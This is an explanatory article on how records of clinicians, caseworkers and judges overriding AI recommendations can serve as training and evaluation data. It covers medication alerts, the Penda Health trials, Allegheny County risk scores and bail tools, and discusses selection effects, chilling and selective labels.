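# Using Expert Overrides of AI Recommendations as Feedback Without Discouraging Overrides

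## What an override is and what its record can be used for

Doctors, nurses, pilots and caseworkers increasingly make decisions after software has suggested a drug, a route or a risk rating. A *recommendation* is an action or judgement that an AI or rule-based system proposes to an expert, who makes the decision. An *override* is the expert's decision to reject or modify the recommendation. Overrides interest the people who build these systems because each one may mark a real case in which a qualified person found the recommendation inadequate, although the expert may also have overridden it just because they were busy.

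*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from heart failure. A primary care clinician is looking after a 67-year-old with Stage C heart failure, meaning that symptoms have appeared. An AI platform recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician does not start it and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead.

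A clinician may override a recommendation to start a drug because the patient's potassium is too high, because the clinic requires a cardiologist's approval for the drug, or because the clinician has never started anyone on it and doesn't want this patient to be the first. Singh and colleagues sort such reasons into five types, and not all of them count against the recommendation.

The clinician could accept, modify or reject the recommendation. *Accepting* means carrying it out as it stands. *Modifying* means doing something different but closely related, such as starting the drug at another dose. *Rejecting* means taking another course, as the clinician did here. Modifying and rejecting both count as overriding. The distinction between them is not sharp, since Singh and colleagues allow that the alternative in a rejection may also be related to the original advice, and two software teams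 could easily log the same referral differently.

### What the record holds

An *override record* is the stored data on one such decision. The version that Singh and colleagues propose has seven fields, which for the heart-failure patient would look roughly like this:

| Field | Content in the heart-failure case |
|---|---|
| Patient's state | Age 67, Stage C heart failure, kidney function, potassium level |
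| Recommendation | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor |
| Response | Reject |
| Action | Refer to cardiology |
| Clinician | Identity of the person who decided |
| Context | Payment contract under which the clinic works |
| Later outcome | Hospital admission within 90 days, for example |

The context field is included because how a clinic is paid can affect how its referrals should be interpreted. A clinic paid per visit loses no money by referring a patient, but a clinic paid according to whether the patient improves loses money from the delay, so its referral probably has a cause other than money. The outcome field starts empty, and someone has to fill it in weeks or months later.

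The record has no field for the clinician's reason, which Singh and colleagues would infer from patterns across many decisions. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, include the override reason in the minimum data a hospital should log, along with the model version, the time, and what the screen displayed and to whom. Hospitals need the version number to tell whether a complaint from March applies to the model running in June. Without proof of display, an alert that nobody saw looks the same in the log as one that a clinician read and refused. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it on patient data.

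A full record includes the case, the recommendation, the expert's identity, response and action, any reason given, the circumstances and the outcome. Most uses also require the same data about acceptances. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that experts override, so it cannot be calculated from overrides alone.

### Three uses of the same data

An organisation that holds such records can use them to train the model, to evaluate the model, or to judge the expert.

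Training means altering the system so that it gives different advice next time. A forerunner used ordinary hospital alerts, the pop-up warnings in electronic records. In February 2024 Vanderbilt University Medical Center described a project in which Siru Liu and her team trained a model on two years of staff responses to nearly 3 million alerts to predict which ones users would dismiss. They then turned the predictions into suggested exceptions to the alert rules. Users were less likely, for example, to accept a reminder about breast cancer screening when the patient was in a hospice. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and another 20 agreed with best practice, according to interviews with clinicians. Those 96 changes were a small share of the suggestions, but they would have removed 9.3% of all the alerts.

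Singh and colleagues would go further and treat every override as a labelled preference, a record that an expert preferred one action to another for a particular patient. Developers already train language models on human comparisons of this kind, and clinical work could supply many more. They roughly estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients handles 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months without extra work.

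Evaluation uses the override record to measure how good the system is, without changing it. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a small experiment from 2026, shows how hard it is to do this without also measuring the people. Three radiologists wrote reports with an AI that suggested text. They accepted about 59% of its suggestions overall, and 68%, 66% and 41% individually. The overall rate is a score for the software, but the individual rates make the third radiologist look either obstinate or unusually careful. Acceptance rates alone can't show which is true.

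Experts are likely to worry most about override records being used to judge them. A well-documented example comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, whose AI Consult tool uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions. A red alert signals a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it and may then change the decision or leave it alone. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's managers could see the inputs, the AI's output and the final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They summarized these records with one number, the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red.

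Penda used that log to monitor the tool. It also told each clinician with access to the tool their personal rate and which tenth of their peer group it put them in. At the start of the study, the rate was 35% to 40% both among clinicians with the tool and in a comparison group for whom the software ran silently in the background. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began coaching, recognition and peer comparison, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

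Much of that change was probably for the good. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. But the left-in-red rate does not distinguish sound refusals from careless ones, so a clinician who had good grounds for ignoring a red alert dropped in the ranking just like one who had not read it. The physicians found a clinically meaningful diagnostic error in fewer than half (46.2%) of the visits where the final diagnostic check was red. That figure is only a rough guide, because it includes visits from the comparison group and physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed.

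The same stored data can be put to any of the three uses. The clinician's identity is the clearest example. Singh and colleagues need it for training because their method gives more weight to overrides by skilled clinicians, so it must estimate each clinician's competence in each area of medicine. They mention analysis for supervisors as one application of a finer version of that estimate. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest breaking override rates down by specialty, ward, seniority and role "where governance permits", to find where a system or its users need help. They also warn against using a related measure, how heavily clinicians edit AI-written notes, as a stand-alone target for managing performance.

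Experts know all this, at least in outline. Penda's clinicians received their own scores. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey of hospital nursing professionals in which 65% said they experienced behavioural tracking. Behavioural tracking covers more than override logs, but a nurse who believes the hospital tracks her behaviour has little reason to assume that her clicks on "reject" are an exception.

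### How often experts override

The best-known override rates come from medication alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Writers on clinical AI, including Singh and colleagues, often repeat this range, but most of the alerts were simple rules that warned of a recorded allergy, a drug interaction, a dose outside the usual limits or a duplicate prescription. Such a rule compares the prescription with a stored list or threshold and uses little other information about the patient. When clinicians gave reasons for overriding, two of the most common were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

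A high override rate does not show that the alerts were bad. Across studies, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy warnings and 0% to 95% for drug interactions.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, also at Penda, that now provides a figure for AI recommendations. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23% if only outright refusal counts, and about 80% if partial following also counts, as it does under the definition above. The lower number would put AI advice well below the whole range for medication alerts, and the higher one would put it near the top.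 Clinicians mostly answer an allergy pop-up with a yes or a no, whereas a paragraph from a language model can contain several suggestions, so some of this difference comes from the form of the advice rather than from how much clinicians trust it.

The panel rated 91.8% of those outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and it considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so even if the panel objected to all 195, it found at least 521 of the 805 full or partial departures unjustified. A developer who treated every departure as a correction would be learning largely from what the panel saw as mistakes.

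Override rates also depend on the denominator. In a 2026 experiment, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the middle ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They rejected the AI's answer in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their first one, or 20.8%. Those 104 rejections are 8% of all 1,300 assessments. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, give a range of 12% to 38% from four studies, but elsewhere in the review they count only one study that reported override rates, so the range deserves little weight. There is not yet a single rate for AI to compare with the old 46% to 96%.

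### Selection effects and chilling

One of two problems with learning from these records is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the cases with usable data and those without it. An override record can exist only where the system made a recommendation and an expert objected. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used at hundreds of American hospitals, missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis in an outside test at one academic centre. A missed patient triggers no alert for a clinician to override, so the worst failures of such a system do not appear in its override log.

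Overrides also miss the errors that experts accept. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of the Penda tool, which clinicians consulted by pressing a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of its responses and found potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians had adopted that advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42, and not at all in 48. Follow-up found no harm to patients. Searching the log for outright rejections would have found at most 48 of the 115 responses. The clinicians did not simply follow the tool, since they changed nothing in response to it in 62% of all encounters.

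Part of the explanation may be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The Penda review cannot show whether this is so, because it does not record what the clinicians would have done unaided. The middle-ear experiment provides better evidence because it recorded a first diagnosis before the AI's appeared. In 13 cases, a clinician started with the right answer, saw a different one from the AI and finished with a wrong one. Clinicians also corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's answer, so the tool's benefit there far outweighed the harm from the bias. But a log of only the final decisions would show an accepted error as an ordinary agreement.

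The other problem is *chilling*, a fall in experts' willingness to override that is caused by the recording or use of their overrides rather than by better recommendations. A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to spot. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Experts reject 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones, an override rate of 15%. Management then starts to circulate individual rates, and the experts become more cautious, rejecting only 40 of the wrong recommendations and 60 of the right ones. The override rate falls to 10%, which looks as if the model has improved and the staff have become more cooperative. But experts now carry out 60 wrong recommendations instead of 40, and the developers receive a third fewer corrections.

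This could explain part of the fall in Penda's left-in-red rate. The fall could equally come from faster software, good coaching or clinicians learning to avoid the mistakes that set off red alerts. The study has evidence for the last explanation, because the share of visits with a red alert at the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, among clinicians with the tool. The rate alone cannot separate these causes. Chilling also worsens the selection effect, because the objections that experts stop making are unlikely to be a random sample. A junior clinician with a doubtful case and a poor ranking has more reason to keep quiet than a professor with an obvious case. The practical question is whether an organisation can use its record of expert overrides without changing the behaviour it records.

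## Why experts override and what that says about the AI

To train a model on past cases, a developer needs a label for each one, meaning the answer the model should have given. Overrides are unreliable labels because experts sometimes reject good recommendations, and the log entry looks the same as when they reject bad ones. Marking every rejected recommendation as an error would therefore mislabel some cases.

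### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by their cause and say which part of the system each type should change.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician has information about the patient that is missing from the system's data | The patient admits to not taking the tablets | The data about patients that the system receives |
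| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | An experienced doctor won't start an SGLT2 inhibitor at a potassium level of 5.6 | The model's scoring of the options |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but cannot act now | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | A rule of the institution takes precedence | A cardiologist must approve the drug | The system's data about local rules |
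| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the help on the screen |

Only a judgement override is direct evidence that the model scored the options badly. A context override may also mean that the advice was wrong for the patient, but retraining on it won't help much until the missing fact is added to the data. Without that fact, a patient whose clinician accepted the drug and one whose clinician refused it would look identical, and retraining could only make the model's predictions for both less certain.

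Singh and colleagues would drop workflow overrides from the training data but still count them, because a high rate suggests that the advice is hard to carry out. The line between workflow and judgement is debatable, since an AI that keeps recommending a twenty-minute conversation in a ten-minute appointment is arguably giving bad advice. For a capability override, the recommendation stays the same and the clinician gets help following it. In the heart-failure case, the screen could show that the patient's potassium and kidney function are within the safe range, along with a suggested starting dose and a date for the next blood test.

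Clinicians do not label their overrides with these types, so software has to infer them. Singh and colleagues suggest four clues. The first is what the clinician did instead. Another drug of the same class suggests context or judgement, while a completely different plan suggests protocol or capability. The second is the clinician's history, because someone who overrides throughout one area of medicine may lack skill in it. The third is what colleagues do. If 85% of the most skilled clinicians accept a recommendation that this one rejects, capability becomes the more likely explanation. The fourth is any reason the clinician gave. The software would estimate a probability for each type, which a learning algorithm could use to weight the override.

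These clues can mislead. A referral to cardiology could reflect a clinic rule, a lack of confidence, or a doctor's view that this particular patient is too complicated for primary care. A clinician who alone noticed a real problem will also look less skilled when compared with colleagues. Singh and colleagues expect patients' outcomes to expose some of these mistakes, since overrides caused by a lack of skill should lead to worse results. They developed the types on a single platform and have not yet reported testing them.

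The reasons clinicians choose for themselves fit the types only loosely. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times, choosing a reason from a list each time. In 650 cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They said they would order a different dose in only 11. The reasons in 98 typed comments included disagreement with the advice, patients who could not tolerate the drug and decisions left to another doctor. A developer who trained a model on all 742 overrides as rejections of the treatment would mislabel most of them, because the clinicians were mostly postponing a decision.

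### Judging overrides case by case

A reviewer with access to the patient's chart can judge whether an override was justified. Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions. Across all the types of medication alert reviewed, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share ranged from 98% for duplicate prescriptions and 96.5% for allergies down to 26.4% for drug substitutions suggested because of the patient's age and 2.2% for those suggested because of poor kidney function. An override of a duplicate warning was therefore nearly always a reason to fix the alert, while an override of a kidney warning was nearly always the clinician's mistake.

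These proportions differ with other software. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode 88.5% of about 24,000 medication alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. In this review, most overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate. The hospital had replaced its own carefully tuned system with a commercial one. The new system added warnings about potassium and magnesium supplements, and these warnings made up half of the kidney alerts reviewed.

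Many of the justified overrides in Boston came from flaws in the data. Clinicians overrode 99 allergy alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol) that matched an entry in the patient's allergy list. The entry named acetaminophen alone in only 10 of them. The others named a combination product, such as acetaminophen with oxycodone, so the other ingredient may have caused the reaction. Other alerts warned of two blood thinners at once when the doctor was replacing one with the other.

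Reviewers found 16.5 actual or possible drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides. The reviewers who looked for injuries did not know whether the pharmacists had judged the override appropriate, which makes the comparison more credible. But 52 of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and an observational comparison cannot establish that the overrides caused them. Even so, a hospital that switched off its most frequently overridden alerts could lose some important warnings.

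Sometimes the override rate provides no information. Over one year in 2017 and 2018, clinicians overrode all 42,195 alerts of two kidney-related kinds for hospital inpatients. Reviewers sampled 300 of each kind. Among alerts that advised avoiding a drug, 29.6% were appropriate, and 76.5% of the overrides were appropriate. Those figures add up to 106.1%, so in at least 6% of cases both the alert and the override were appropriate. This might happen when a doctor accepts a real risk because the alternatives are worse.

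Acceptance is no better than an override as a label. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers examined 382 medication alerts, of which doctors had overridden 200. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were irrelevant. The low share of relevant alerts is not surprising, because the sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts were frequently overridden. Singh and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary clinician who accepts 95% of all recommendations, and whose agreement is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

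For language models the balance may be quite different. The panel in the Nairobi trial found most departures from the AI's advice unjustified, whereas the Boston pharmacists mostly sided with the clinicians. Different patients and standards may explain part of this, but simple arithmetic would produce such a change as AI improves. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that experts override, and the *false-override rate* is the share of correct ones that they override. Suppose these stay fixed at 60% and 10%, and the system makes 1,000 recommendations:

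| Wrong recommendations | Justified overrides | Mistaken overrides | Share justified |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The experts behave the same way in all three rows, so a developer who treats overrides as error labels gets worse labels as the system improves, unless the experts also get better at telling good advice from bad.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

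Reviewers' verdicts are also opinions, and reviewers may share the clinicians' blind spots. A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a way to identify wrong recommendations without relying on opinion. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where workers decide whether to send a call for investigation, or "screen it in". Since August 2016, a tool had used county records to give them a risk score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child was to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

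For some calls, the software wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's record, so the worker saw an incorrect score. The county could later recalculate the score from corrected data, so for each of these calls the researchers had both the score the worker saw and the one the worker should have seen.

This made the fault a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that varies one factor much as an experiment would. Nobody could ethically show false scores about real children on purpose. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) explain in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the workers did not know about the fault. The workers therefore had no special reason to distrust the tool. The researchers could compare calls with the same score on the screen but different correct scores. If workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated both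 groups at the same rate.

Workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have been mandatory screen-ins at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later home visits gave some support to these choices. In the 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

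Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all mandatory marks and 43% of the mistaken ones. The difference is real but small, so one override of a mandatory mark was only weak evidence that the mark was wrong.

The experiment has limits. The fault was not random, because only families with something in their records could have it replaced by a false zero. Workers could still see the correct records in the county's data system, so they may have noticed that a score looked wrong, or they may have decided from the records and the call and paid little attention to the score. "Wrong" here means only that the software miscalculated the score. A correctly calculated score can still mislead workers about a particular child, and they were supposed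 to consider other things, such as what the caller had told them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that access to the records had helped, along with years of working without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested for an effect of experience and found that workers who had started before the tool was introduced followed its scores less closely than newer colleagues did. But they found no evidence that these workers compensated better for the fault. A worker who overrides more often may therefore not be catching more errors.

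More recently, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they departed from a score, they explained that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. Under the scheme above, these reasons would be partly judgement and partly context. The caseworkers showed no opposition to algorithms in principle. They may have arrived at some of their explanations only after deciding. A log would also show caseworkers agreeing or disagreeing with a middling score even when they had ignored it.

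### What reasons add

A typed reason for an override can sometimes directly reveal a fault. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Massachusetts, clinicians could add a comment when they overrode an alert. The hospitals kept the comments for audit and did not normally use them to fix alerts, until a student happened to notice how annoyed some clinicians sounded. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) then checked up to 50 comments for each of the 120 alert rules that had at least 10, comparing them with patients' charts and the rules' logic.

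They classed 62 of the 120 rules as broken, meaning at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as designed but did not account for something important in the chart. Together these 75 were more than a quarter of all rules that fired during the study. One rule kept recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the software filed carvedilol under a different class. Clinicians' comments included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Another rule warned of low potassium when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood sample had spoiled) instead of a number. After staff fixed the rule, it fired 474 times a week, down from 977.

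The content of the comments was much more useful than their number for finding faulty rules. Since 75 of the 120 rules had faults, 20 chosen at random would include about 12 faulty ones. Aaron and colleagues found only 8 among the 20 rules that drew comments most often, but 16 among the 20 with the highest share of comments containing angry words or punctuation. A trained text classifier found 17 but took considerably more work. The hospital group chose the simpler method and began emailing its alert team all comments daily, with the angry ones highlighted.

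Reading every comment is harder when there are many, and Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, now an old language model, summarize the comments on eight alerts. Five specialists, who did not know who had written each summary, rated GPT-4's summaries as equally accurate as those of two physicians and more complete. For an alert about prescribing naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, the reasons for overriding included that the patient already had naloxone, had declined it, or was under another doctor's care. The first reason calls for a check of the medication list, the second perhaps for no change, and the third for an alert to someone else.

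But many clinicians give no usable reason. In the Boston intensive care units, where a reason was optional for drug-interaction alerts, clinicians gave one for 27.9% of the overrides under review, and about two thirds of those reasons were "will monitor". Requiring a reason would produce more entries, though not necessarily more informative ones, and may also change the decision itself. Even a reason that seems to report a faulty alert needs checking. Among alerts that clinicians had dismissed as an "inaccurate warning", reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 dismissals of allergy alerts but with none of the 15 dismissals of drug-interaction alerts.

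Developers can also look for patterns in the overrides without asking for reasons. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes the Vanderbilt project that turned predicted dismissals into changes to alert rules. For each alert, the researchers collected 2,689 facts about the patient, the user and the setting, all from before the alert appeared. Their best model ranked a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen dismissed one about 92% of the time. They then extracted rules of the form "if the patient is in this department, the user is less likely to accept". They kept a rule only if, among other tests, users had dismissed more than 98% of the alerts it covered.

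Some of these rules exposed obvious faults in the alerts. A warning against certain painkillers in pregnancy was firing on the postpartum ward, where the patients had already given birth. Vanderbilt's staff had found this fault themselves and excluded the ward in August 2020. The count of 96 helpful suggestions may understate the method's value, because 425 of the suggestions were about alerts the hospital had retired by spring 2023.

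Other suggestions from the method would have been dangerous. One was to hide an urgent alert about suicidal patients from staff logged in under a behavioural health department, because they dismissed it more than 98% of the time. Clinicians told the researchers that the login department had nothing to do with whether a patient needed an assessment, and that the staff might need retraining. An alert can therefore be right even when a group of professionals almost always dismisses it.

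At another hospital, the fault lay in a suicide alert for nurses, and retraining them would not have fixed it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) reports that the alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. The alert also offered nurses no action they could take from within it.

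## Selection effects in override data

Chart reviews and typed reasons can explain the overrides in a log, but they reveal nothing about the wrong recommendations that experts accepted. The number of those depends on the experts as well as the AI, and the override rate mixes the two together. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-override rate. Then:

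override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term covers the wrong recommendations that experts override, and the second covers the correct ones. A hospital can read the override rate from its log, but one number cannot fix three unknowns. Here are three hypothetical situations, each with 1,000 recommendations:

| | Baseline | Better AI | Quieter experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Error rate (*e*) | 10% | 4% | 10% |
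| Detection rate (*d*) | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| False-override rate (*f*) | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Justified overrides | 60 | 24 | 45 |
| Mistaken overrides | 45 | 48 | 27 |
| **All overrides** | **105** | **72** | **72** |
| **Missed errors** | **40** | **16** | **55** |

Suppose a hospital starts at the baseline and its overrides later fall from 105 to 72. The log would show the same drop whether the AI had improved or the experts had become more reluctant to object to an unchanged AI. In the first case, missed errors would have fallen from 40 to 16, and in the second they would have risen to 55.

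Reviewing the overrides would separate these two cases, but a manager could easily misread the result. Only a third of overrides are justified when the AI has improved, compared with 62.5% when the experts override less readily and 57% at the baseline. The experts who override less readily look more discerning, although they now miss more errors. The review also would not reveal the AI's error rate, since 24 justified overrides could mean that the experts caught 60% of 40 errors or 30% of 80.

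Override rates change for reasons unrelated to the AI. American judges who decide on bail often see an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before a competitive election, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The algorithm is very unlikely to have improved only for that period. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement brought little visible benefit.

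### Outcomes that nobody sees

The outcome of a case may not show whether the expert or the AI was right, because it reflects only the action the expert took. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this selection problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could use repayment data to check a loan officer's override only if the officer had approved an application that the AI would have refused. If the officer refused one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan to repay.

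In bail decisions, the outcome needed to judge an override is known only when the judge is more lenient than the tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk tool recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and overrode it in 232. In 162 of the overrides, the judge asked only for a signature when the tool recommended cash, so the researchers could see whether the person missed court or committed a new crime. In the other 70, the judge demanded cash when the tool recommended a signature, and nobody can know how those people would have behaved without cash bail. A developer who used only overrides with known outcomes would keep all 162 lenient overrides and lose all 70 strict ones.

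The 70 cases also limit how precisely anyone can compare the judge with the tool. The judge made 70 errors that the tool would have avoided if all 70 people would have behaved well, but avoided 70 errors that the tool would have made if all of them would have offended. By the formula D'Amour gives, with both kinds of error weighted equally, the possible difference between their error counts spans 140 cases, or about 15% of the 948.

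The trial also shows that a log can miss disagreements. In another 943 cases the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, and the judge's decision differed from it in 30.1% of them, compared with 24.5% of the cases where the judge did see it. Seeing the recommendation apparently removed almost a fifth of the disagreements, because judges were persuaded by it or deferred to it. An override log would not contain those disagreements unless someone had recorded the judge's view before the judge saw the recommendation.

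In medicine, when a patient gets one drug, no one can observe how they would have done on another. Singh and colleagues point out that outcomes also go missing because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and because records capture deaths and hospital admissions much better than slow decline at home. The experts may not see the outcomes either. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the workers who screened calls in Allegheny County did not learn what happened to the families afterwards, whether or not there was an investigation. This gave them little chance to improve their detection rate.

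Sometimes another organisation has recorded the outcome for everyone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some child protection teams could consult a risk score. The trial used hospital records, which exist whether or not a worker investigates. Hospital visits for injuries were 29% less frequent among children whose teams had the score. The records also suggest that departing from the score was often sensible, since workers correctly picked out some high-scoring children who later came to little harm. But an investigation can prevent an injury, so even these records do not show what would have happened to investigated children if no one had investigated.

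A model trained on selective labels can learn the reverse of the true relationship. Imagine 1,000 patients with normal ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 50 of whom (5%) have a heart condition that an ECG cannot detect. Doctors notice symptoms and test 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the healthy patients. So 45 of the 140 tested patients (32%) have the condition, compared with only 5 of the 860 untested patients. Suppose 25% of patients with abnormal ECGs have heart disease, and doctors test nearly all of them. A model trained on the tested patients will then predict a higher risk for patients with normal ECGs than for those with abnormal ones.

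In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found signs of this in real data. They trained three ECG models on patients who had had an invasive heart test, to predict who would need a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, the models ranked a patient who needed one above a patient who did not 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked those who went on to have a major cardiac event above those who did not 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model trained only on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 31%, while models trained on types of heart attack that do show on an ECG scored 68% to 71%.

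Some of the drop may come from the two groups' different outcome measures, which were used because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent. But the mechanism applies directly to context overrides. A clinician who orders a test against the AI's advice because of a symptom missing from the data adds this kind of patient to the training set.

### Predictions that change their own labels

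Labels can also be wrong when experts follow the AI. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, and the doctors believe it and switch from treatment to palliative care. The patient then dies, so the prediction is recorded as correct.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this with 31,269 intensive care records, in which about 10% of patients died. They changed a patient's label from survival to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it. They then retrained the model on the altered data and repeated the process.

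With accurate labels, regular retraining worked better than keeping a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated. With the altered labels and full trust, the old model performed better. The retrained model's false-positive rate, the share of survivors it predicted would die, kept rising. In one of the tests, a common overall score that measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk stayed steady, so a hospital that monitored only that score would have missed the increase. Retraining on the latest year alone, which is often good advice when hospitals change their practice, was among the worst options.

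Overrides slow this process. If a doctor ignores the prediction and continues treatment, the patient can survive, which produces a correct label. In the simulation, false positives grew more slowly when clinicians followed the model only part of the time. Discouraging overrides could therefore harm the next version of the model as well as current patients.

The simulation is a worst case because it assumes that every patient the clinicians wrongly give up on dies. Adam and colleagues also tried a crude remedy, discarding the data on every new patient whose death the model had predicted, and it worked nearly as well as removing exactly the false labels. This remedy may not work elsewhere, because in this dataset it helped even without feedback.

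Good predictions can also make the labels misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a warning can prompt early treatment that prevents the illness. Suppose a system warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and 40 of the 60 stay well as a result. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so 80 of the warnings look like false alarms when only 40 were. Retraining on these outcomes would teach the system not to warn about patients like those its warnings helped.

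### Recommendations that disappear

Retraining can also remove a type of recommendation, after which nobody can override it or discover that it was right. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the AI's referral advice, so retraining lowers that advice's score and the system shows it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist no longer get a referral. When their heart failure gets worse, it looks like the ordinary course of the disease, and nothing in the record connects it to the missing advice.

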